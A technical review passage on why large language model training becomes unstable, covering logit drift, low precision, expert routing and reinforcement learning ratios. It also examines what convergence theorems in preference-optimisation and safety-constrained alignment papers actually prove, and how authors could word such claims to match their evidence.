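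*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of remedies applied at the same step of a failing low-precision training run. Clipping the queries and keys restored healthy training for both random seeds, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Changing how the softmax subtracts its maximum left the losses at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the attention scores also worked, but only when the cap reduced the gradient flowing back to the queries and keys.

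Large scores are not always dangerous, however. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any further training. Fine-tuning the model on its own outputs changed that maximum by no more than 1%, and clipping at 100 made the paper's own optimiser perform worse. Growth in the scores may therefore be a better warning sign than their size.

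### Drifting output logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so its derivatives with respect to the logits add up to zero and don't push the average logit up or down. In the three-token example at the start of the report, they are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Adam breaks this balance by rescaling each weight's gradient separately. On its first step it reduces every gradient to its sign, so with one weight per logit the three values become 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. The update then lowers the average logit, and such shifts can accumulate over many steps.

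In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, but large models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even integers. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 drift up by 300, they become 302, 301 and 300, and BF16 rounds 301 to 300. This changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues show that this rounding error can make training diverge. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the usual recommendation for that size. At high learning rates, the loss in some runs looked normal for most of training, then rose and never recovered. In a smaller model, the output logits grew at every precision, but training diverged only in BF16. Training stayed stable when the output layer used 32-bit arithmetic (FP32).

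A widely used remedy is z-loss, which adds λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of exp z over the vocabulary and λ is typically 10⁻⁴. Shifting all the logits by c adds c to log Z, so the penalty has a curvature of 2λ in exactly the direction where cross-entropy has none. This extra convexity seems to help, but two methods that leave the loss unchanged also improved stability. One subtracts the average output vector after each step, and the other trains the output layer with SGD and momentum, which preserves the zero sum. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that all three methods keep the rounding error small, which is a simpler explanation of their success than convexity. Their largest model had 1.4 billion weights. They removed weight decay for the long runs because weight decay delays the failure, so the same drift may be slower in ordinary large runs.

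### Outliers and routing in pretraining

DeepSeek traced its spikes to extreme values inside the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. The experts use SwiGLU, an activation that multiplies two functions of its input, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output. DeepSeek limited one factor to between −10 and 10 and the other to at most 10. It also began using slightly older weights to choose experts than to do the rest of the computation, so that a bad update could not immediately change the routing as well. This technique adds about 20% to training time while active, and the software switches it on only after a spike. *DeepSeek-V4* describes both methods as effective but leaves open why they work.

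*InfiX-V1* (2026) likewise attributes most of its spikes to activation outliers and low precision. Computing the model's position information in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. The team added a SwiGLU limit partway through training, after spikes had appeared. The loss rose briefly, then dropped below that of a run that continued without the limit. This comparison is stronger evidence than most large runs provide, because the two versions were trained identically until the limit was added.

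*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 400 billion weights. In early runs, the router sent too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and two other adjustments each helped only temporarily. Short of time, the team then made six changes at once, including a new way to balance the experts, BF16 in place of 8-bit arithmetic, three more layers without experts, and z-loss. The next run covered 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but the team could not say which change was responsible.

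The run began without z-loss because a bug had set its weight to zero. When the team switched it on mid-run to stop the largest logits from growing, they had to reduce the weight from the planned 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ because larger values destabilised the network. A term that adds curvature in the logits can therefore disturb a network that has trained without it.

### Two sources of error in reinforcement learning

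Reinforcement learning at this scale uses two separate programs. An inference engine generates responses quickly, and a training engine computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, they give slightly different probabilities, because they carry out the arithmetic in different ways. Let μ_old be the policy as the inference engine computes it and π_old the same policy in the training engine. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the probability ratio for each token into two factors:

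π/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π/π_old)

The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines. The second measures staleness, or how far training has moved the policy since it generated the data.

Both matter because the token-level objective only approximates the expected reward of a whole response. The exact correction for a response is the product of its token ratios. If each ratio is 1 + δ_t, the usual objective replaces the product with 1 + Σδ_t, which is accurate only when the deviations are small. For a response of 1,000 tokens whose ratios are all 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If the ratios are all 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. This gap does not depend on whether the surrogate is convex in the logits, so a convex surrogate built from the same stale samples could approximate the true reward just as poorly.

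The Qwen team at Alibaba tested this account with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When each batch was used for only one update, the basic policy gradient with a correction for the mismatch was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and a way to keep the routing fixed.

### Precision

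*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reward failed to grow during reinforcement learning and that the training and inference engines disagreed about the probabilities of sampled tokens. The team checked the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to large activations in the output layer. Computing that layer in FP32 raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to increase. The same change prevented divergence in the small pretraining runs, so low precision in the output layer can cause failures under both convex and non-convex losses.

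Adam's default settings also caused problems. Most gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, but Adam adds a constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the denominator of each update. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, that constant shrinks the update to about a millionth of its intended size. The team lowered it to 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves about 91% of the intended update, and reduced β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95. Long repetitive responses could also destabilise training because they produced large gradients, so the software stopped generating a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs.

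Higher precision may not remove the mismatch permanently. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch grows as training proceeds. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals kept it at a safe level, which suggests that the size of the updates contributes to it. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents a system for bitwise-consistent reinforcement learning, intended to eliminate the mismatch at its source.

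### Routing and sequence-level ratios

Mixtures of experts make both factors of the ratio less reliable, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that in a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after every gradient update. The token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO did not converge properly. Some collapses were irreversible, even after going back to an earlier checkpoint with new settings.

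The Qwen team's first solution was Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen under the old policy and reuses them during training. A variant records the inference engine's choices instead, which also reduces the mismatch between the training and inference engines. With replay, however, the policy being trained is not quite the one that will run afterwards. The recorded routes also go out of date, so *PR2* (2026) proposes predicting how the router will change.

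GSPO, the method that Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduce, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response y:

s = (π(y)/π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so fluctuations in individual tokens partly cancel. The clip range is correspondingly narrow, from 1 − 0.0003 to 1 + 0.0004, compared with 1 − 0.2 to 1 + 0.27 for GRPO. For 1,000 tokens, the upper limit still allows the probability of the whole response to grow by 49%.

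On a model with 30 billion weights, GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher than GRPO with it, using the same amount of computation and clipping about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team then used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. GSPO's loss is bounded and therefore not convex in the logits, so the 30-billion-weight run is a counterexample to the idea that stable training requires such convexity. In the much smaller comparison with Logits Convex Optimization, GSPO did no better than GRPO. The models in that comparison had no experts, so the results are consistent with routing being the main problem that GSPO solves.

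### Clipped weights and limits on probability

The main methods differ in how they weight each sampled token's gradient, ∇log π, and in when they discard it. The table leaves out constant factors such as response length.

| Method | Weight on the token's gradient | When the gradient becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Aρ | The token's ratio has passed the clip limit in the direction of the update |
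| GSPO | As | The response's ratio has passed the limit in that direction |
| CISPO | A·min(ρ, 1+ε) | Never |
| DPPO | Aρ | The policy has moved too far and the update would move it further |

The MiniMax team developed CISPO. They noticed that words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a useful change in reasoning, were rare in the base model's output. The ratios for these tokens rose quickly, so GRPO clipped the tokens after the first of 16 updates per batch. CISPO limits each token's weight but always keeps its gradient. When the team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps. Each CISPO update follows the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood, and the corresponding loss is concave in the logits for every token with a negative advantage.

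DPPO, from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, decides whether to discard a gradient based on how much the probability distribution has changed. Its simplest version measures |π(a) − μ_old(a)| for the sampled token. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, while CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient collapsed as the mismatch between the training and inference engines grew.

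The paper then reports a search for the smallest intervention that would keep the unclipped method from collapsing. It was enough to block updates for which the advantage was negative and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

These harmful updates are linked to convexity in a way the paper does not discuss. A probability can fall by 0.5 only if it starts at 0.5 or higher, and in that region the loss for a negative advantage is concave in the logits. The result therefore fits the view that non-convexity contributes to collapse. But the mask fixes the problem without making the loss convex, and the updates may be harmful for another reason, since a mistaken penalty does the most damage to what the model has learned when it falls on a token the model considered likely.

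The policy from which the change is measured also matters. When DPPO measured it from π_old instead of μ_old, the limit covered only staleness, so the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Zheng, Lin and colleagues also clip relative to π_old in their baseline, MiniRL, which collapsed in the 1.5-billion-weight test, but they found that clipping with Routing Replay stabilised their 30-billion-weight model. The two groups used different models and systems, so it is unclear how general either result is.

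On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, DPPO without Routing Replay outperformed both GRPO and CISPO with Routing Replay. CISPO collapsed without Routing Replay, although MiniMax had used CISPO successfully in a much longer run. The same non-convex loss can evidently be stable in one system and unstable in another.

### Limits of single-run evidence

A single spike under cross-entropy shows that output-convexity doesn't guarantee stability, and it isn't required for stability either if even one long run with a clipped objective stays stable. Measuring how much a convex loss would have helped would require two runs of the same model from the same checkpoint that differ only in the loss, and none of these teams made that comparison at full scale.

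Comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning does not isolate the effect of a convex loss, because the two also differ in other ways. DeepSeek-V4's largest model began pretraining from random weights, with a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. Reinforcement learning starts from a trained network, often with a rate near 10⁻⁶, 200 times lower. These smaller steps could make a non-convex objective look safer than it would be in pretraining. Stale data and disagreement between the training and inference engines, which are absent from ordinary pretraining, have the opposite effect. Published reports also over-represent runs that produced a model worth releasing, so counting their spikes and collapses would not give a reliable failure rate for either kind of loss.

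## What alignment papers claim about convergence and what their theorems show

Papers that propose a training method usually contain both a theorem and some training runs, and "convergence" in the abstract may refer to either. Five questions help to establish what a paper has shown:

1. In which variable is the objective convex: probabilities, log-ratios, logits or weights?
2. Did the researchers run the algorithm that they analysed?
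3. What does the proof assume about the network, the data and the step size?
4. Which quantity converges, and to what?
5. Are the constants small enough for the guarantee to matter at the scale of the experiments?

### Convex in the wrong variable

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes CPO, which adds an offset to DPO's margin so that the chosen response ends up more likely than the rejected one. One of its proofs assumes a Lipschitz gradient and bounded weights, and uses the loss being "convex in the log-probability space" to conclude that gradient descent reaches the global optimum. But gradient descent updates the weights, and the loss need not be convex in them. For example, a two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² meets the same conditions on any bounded region, since its loss is convex in the output and its gradient is Lipschitz there. Gradient descent started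 at the origin never reaches the optimum, because the gradient there is zero.

The theorem concerns a set of bad policies that still favour the rejected response, though less strongly than the reference does. At most the endpoint of optimisation can avoid this set, although the proof concludes that optimisation avoids it "entirely". If the reference makes the rejected response nine times as likely as the chosen one, training in small steps has to pass through policies with ratios of five and two, which are in the set, before it favours the chosen one.

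Even without a network, whether the loss is convex depends on the choice of variable. Chen, He and colleagues call DPO with a fixed set of responses a convex problem and write it as a minimisation over probabilities, but they prove convexity in the log-ratios. If the reference is uniform and the margin is the plain log-ratio gap, the loss for a pair is log(1 + b/a), where a and b are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. When a = 0.1, the loss is 0.69, 1.39 and 1.79 for b = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The middle value is above the average of the other two, so the loss is not convex in the probabilities. Their conclusion that there is only one optimal policy still holds, because it does not depend on the choice of variable.

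### Convergence rates for DPO

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the speed of DPO depends on how the algorithm picks pairs of responses to compare. Their policy has one free logit per response, and each step uses the exact gradient over all pairs. The error for a pair is the difference between its true reward gap and its preference margin. If the algorithm picks pairs uniformly, every error after T steps is at most 0.588^T.

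The faster sampler picks pairs in proportion to 1/σ′(m), where σ′(m) is the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's current margin m. An error of δ in the margin changes the predicted preference by about σ′(m)δ, so this weighting makes each pair's contribution to the update proportional to δ. With the right step size, one update then leaves only an error of order δ². The error bound after T steps becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is about 0.0000002 after five steps, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

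Shi and colleagues are careful to restrict their convergence rates to "the exact gradient setting" in the abstract, and they list the tabular policy as a limitation in the conclusion. Their theorems also assume rewards between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means annotators prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time, so the theorems don't cover nearly unanimous preferences. In the proof for uniform sampling, the error is multiplied by 2 − 8s at each step, where s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid at the margins that training reaches. This factor is below 1 only while margins stay below about 1.76.

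With noisy gradients, the faster samplers reduce the typical error to 14 times the noise scale if the noise scale is below 1/576. When each comparison gives only one human choice, getting the noise that low takes roughly 1.3 million comparisons involving each response at every step. Shi and colleagues give no guarantee for uniform sampling with noise and leave the question open.

The language-model experiments therefore used a different algorithm, which samples from the current policy and from mixtures of it with the reference. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the model trained this way had a win rate of 80.7 ± 0.8% against the original model, compared with 73.3 ± 0.5% for ordinary DPO and 78.7 ± 0.2% for the best alternative. The same reward model was used to label the training pairs and determine the win rates. These results support the sampler, but three rounds of training a network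 cannot confirm a quadratic convergence rate.

Other DPO theorems simplify the policy in similar ways. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses free logits, a uniform reference policy and a learning rate recalculated at every step. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that online DPO finds the true model when the policy is a linear model with Gaussian noise. The paper calls this a simplified setting, in which prompts and responses are no longer sequences.

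*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies how many comparisons on-policy DPO needs, not how many gradient steps. Part of the analysis uses log-linear policies, which make the preference margin between two whole responses linear in the weights. DPO's loss is then convex in the weights, so this part avoids the nonconvexity that a neural network would introduce. The paper also cites an earlier result that, for offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, a small loss guarantees a good policy only if the data cover the possible responses broadly, whereas online methods need coverage only near the current policy.

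### What converges

A theorem may guarantee something other than the policy's quality. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how often the sign of DPO's margin matches the annotator's preference. The paper points out that the margin compares the responses' probability ratios to the reference, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, and training changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The margin is positive, so the prediction counts as correct, but the policy still produces the rejected response four times as often as the chosen one.

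Chen and Dang (2026) use "convergence" in yet another sense in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, which studies financial control problems. They prove that the best objective value a network can achieve on the training sample approaches the true optimum as the network and the sample grow. Their result does not establish whether training finds that best network. The abstract makes this clear by referring to the "empirical optimum", but the title is easy to misread as a claim about training.

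*Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective* (2025) proves that, for a smooth objective with bounded gradients, the smallest expected squared gradient norm in K steps is at most a constant divided by √K. The bound covers only the gradient, so training could still stop at a poor stationary point. The theorem also assumes that clipping keeps the probability ratio between two limits, which PPO-style clipping does not ensure.

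*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to state such results. It proves a linear convergence rate for a policy loss that has a Lipschitz gradient and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It calls the rate "conditional", and the heading of the proof specifies "a fixed actor loss" (the actor is the policy network), so readers can see that the theorem does not cover a loss that changes as new data arrive.

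Some theorems prove that the policy becomes optimal, but only in small models. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves this for a method that trains a policy on its own reward-weighted samples, with a single prompt and one logit per response. Even in such models, convergence can be too slow to be useful. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem with one prompt, a best response, a second-best response and about 1/ε worthless ones. The probability of the best response must fall to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)) before exact policy gradient comes within ε of the maximum reward and stays there. For ε = 0.0001, that is about 10⁻¹¹, so a policy trained on its own samples would almost never produce the best response again. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, so the training curve would not show this decline.

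### Last-iterate results for preference games

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. Training is then a game in which one policy maximises its win rate and an opponent minimises it. The win rate is linear in each player's probabilities, so the game is convex-concave in them.

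Simple gradient methods can fail to converge even with this structure. If one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it, each simultaneous step of size α multiplies their distance from the solution (0, 0) by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. In bounded games, the average of all the policies can still converge, but using it would require storing every past model. The extragradient method instead provides a last-iterate guarantee, which applies to the final model. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient from the original point. In the same example, each extragradient step multiplies the distance by √(1 − α² + α⁴). For α = 0.1, this factor is 0.995, compared with 1.005 for the simple method.

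Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this method to a game with a KL penalty of strength β. With exact updates, they prove that

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π*‖π_0)

where π* is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The step size η must be at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 responses, halving the bound takes about 14,000 steps. With every 20-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes about 10⁹⁵.

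The abstract claims "last-iterate linear convergence" without mentioning that the policy is tabular, but the conclusion lists this as the first limitation. Zhou and colleagues also show that each update is a gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, which removes the need for an inner loop. This equivalence is exact when the logits themselves are the parameters. In a network with Jacobian J, a small gradient step on the weights changes the logits by JJᵀ times the intended step, so the policies would follow a different path.

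The EGPO language-model experiments also replaced uniform sampling of responses, which would produce mostly nonsense, with high-temperature sampling from the ten most likely tokens. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference model in about 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the best competitor. They won only 51% to 53% of comparisons against MPO, an earlier game-based method. In tabular simulations with larger β, online mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO, although its usual convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. A method may therefore work well even without a theorem showing that its last iterate converges.

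Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the last iterate converges linearly without a KL penalty. Their abstract states the main condition, that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. At such an equilibrium, every response, even gibberish, must win exactly half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The condition could hold for a small set of equally good answers but not for the set of all possible texts.

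*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* describes its linear last-iterate rate as "a property not achieved by previous methods", but the comparison by Zhou and colleagues lists such a rate for MPO in the KL-penalised game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for parametrised policies and reports "a possible stability limitation" of its simpler self-play method. A softmax with one logit per response is also a parametrised policy, so the term "parametrised" alone does not show whether a theorem covers neural networks.

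### Safety constraints

Constrained safety training maximises a policy's helpfulness while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. The usual approach multiplies the safety score by a weight λ ≥ 0 and adds it to the helpfulness reward. Training maximises this combined reward minus a KL penalty, raising λ when the policy violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) state in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the objective is concave in the policy and linear in λ when the policy can be any distribution. For a neural policy with parameters θ, they write that the objective "becomes non-concave in θ".

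Their smallest example has two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the constraint limits the first action's probability to 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference policy. The optimal λ is 1. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, reducing λ to 0.9 would raise the first action's best probability from 0.3 to 0.76. This sensitivity helps explain why the standard method oscillates. Li and colleagues' method, which first predicts each player's next move, converges in this example.

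They prove a linear last-iterate rate when the policy can be any distribution and each update is exact. A corollary for trained weights guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, as the abstract correctly states. The size of that neighbourhood includes a term proportional to

(1 + 1/p_min) Cε/p_min

where ε is the error in each update, C bounds how fast log-probabilities change with the weights, and p_min is the smallest probability of any response. Even if every response were a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, p_min would be at most 1/50,000, so this term would multiply Cε by at least 2.5 billion. For 20-token responses, the factor is about 10¹⁸⁸.

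The corollary's proof also has two gaps for neural networks. It assumes that the set of weights is convex and then treats the set of policies as convex, but a convex set of weights can produce a non-convex set of policies, even for a softmax policy with one weight. The proof also uses ε as the distance from the best policy for each subproblem, whereas the assumption defines ε as the distance from an exact natural-gradient step (a gradient step rescaled to account for how the weights affect the probabilities). The best policy and the result of that step are the same for tabular softmax policies but generally differ for networks. The proof therefore does not fully support Li and colleagues' description of the method as "a robust framework" under "practical policy parameterizations".

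The experiments used a 7-billion-weight model trained with PPO-style clipping and applied the prediction only to λ. Step sizes were deliberately set large enough to make the standard method unstable. The version with prediction met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that predicting changes in λ helps when steps are large, but the experiments did not test the policy update in the theorem or show an advantage over a well-tuned standard method.

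### Claims and defensible wordings

The table sets these results beside those for methods described earlier.

| Method | What the theorem covers | Main obstacle to applying it to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Logits Convex Optimization | Fitting one fixed target | The network must stay nearly linear in its weights |
| Neural PPO-Clip | The best policy from many rounds approaches the optimum | The network must be wide, with two layers, and stay near its random start |
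| COALA | The output layer of a small head reaches its lowest loss | The language model itself stays frozen |
| Functional mirror ascent | The return never falls, and its gradient tends to zero | Steps must be tiny and action values exact |
| Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning | Inner rounds never worsen the objective | Policies are tabular, and fitting a network may undo the gain |
| CPO | The global minimum, by an invalid inference | The loss is convex only in log-probabilities |
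| DPO with uniform pairs | Margins approach the true reward gaps | Each response needs its own logit, and gradients must be exact |
| EGPO | The final policy approaches a KL-penalised equilibrium | The step size shrinks as the number of responses grows |
| Optimistic primal-dual training | The final distribution and λ approach the solution | The error term for networks is enormous, and its proof has gaps |

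Authors can avoid most of these problems by matching each sentence to its evidence. The figures in the examples below are invented.

| Evidence | A sentence the authors could defend |
|---|---|
| Proof about the loss alone | "The loss is convex in the logits but generally not in the weights." |
| Proof with free logits | "With exact gradients, the method converges for tabular policies." |
| Proof with an untested condition | "If the loss stays fixed and satisfies the PL inequality, gradient descent converges linearly. We did not test this inequality." |
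| Proof about the gradient | "The smallest gradient norm tends to zero, which does not rule out a poor stationary point." |
| Measurement during training | "In three runs, the convexity ratio stayed above 0.5 relative to an earlier run's endpoint." |
| Training runs | "Training showed no collapse in our runs (four seeds, 8,000 steps each)." |
| Controlled change of loss | "With the same network, data and tuning budget, 2 of 20 runs collapsed with the convex loss and 11 of 20 with the non-convex one." |

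A claim that training is stable should include the number of runs, because a few successful runs are weak evidence of a low collapse rate. If none of four independent runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 independent runs without a collapse.
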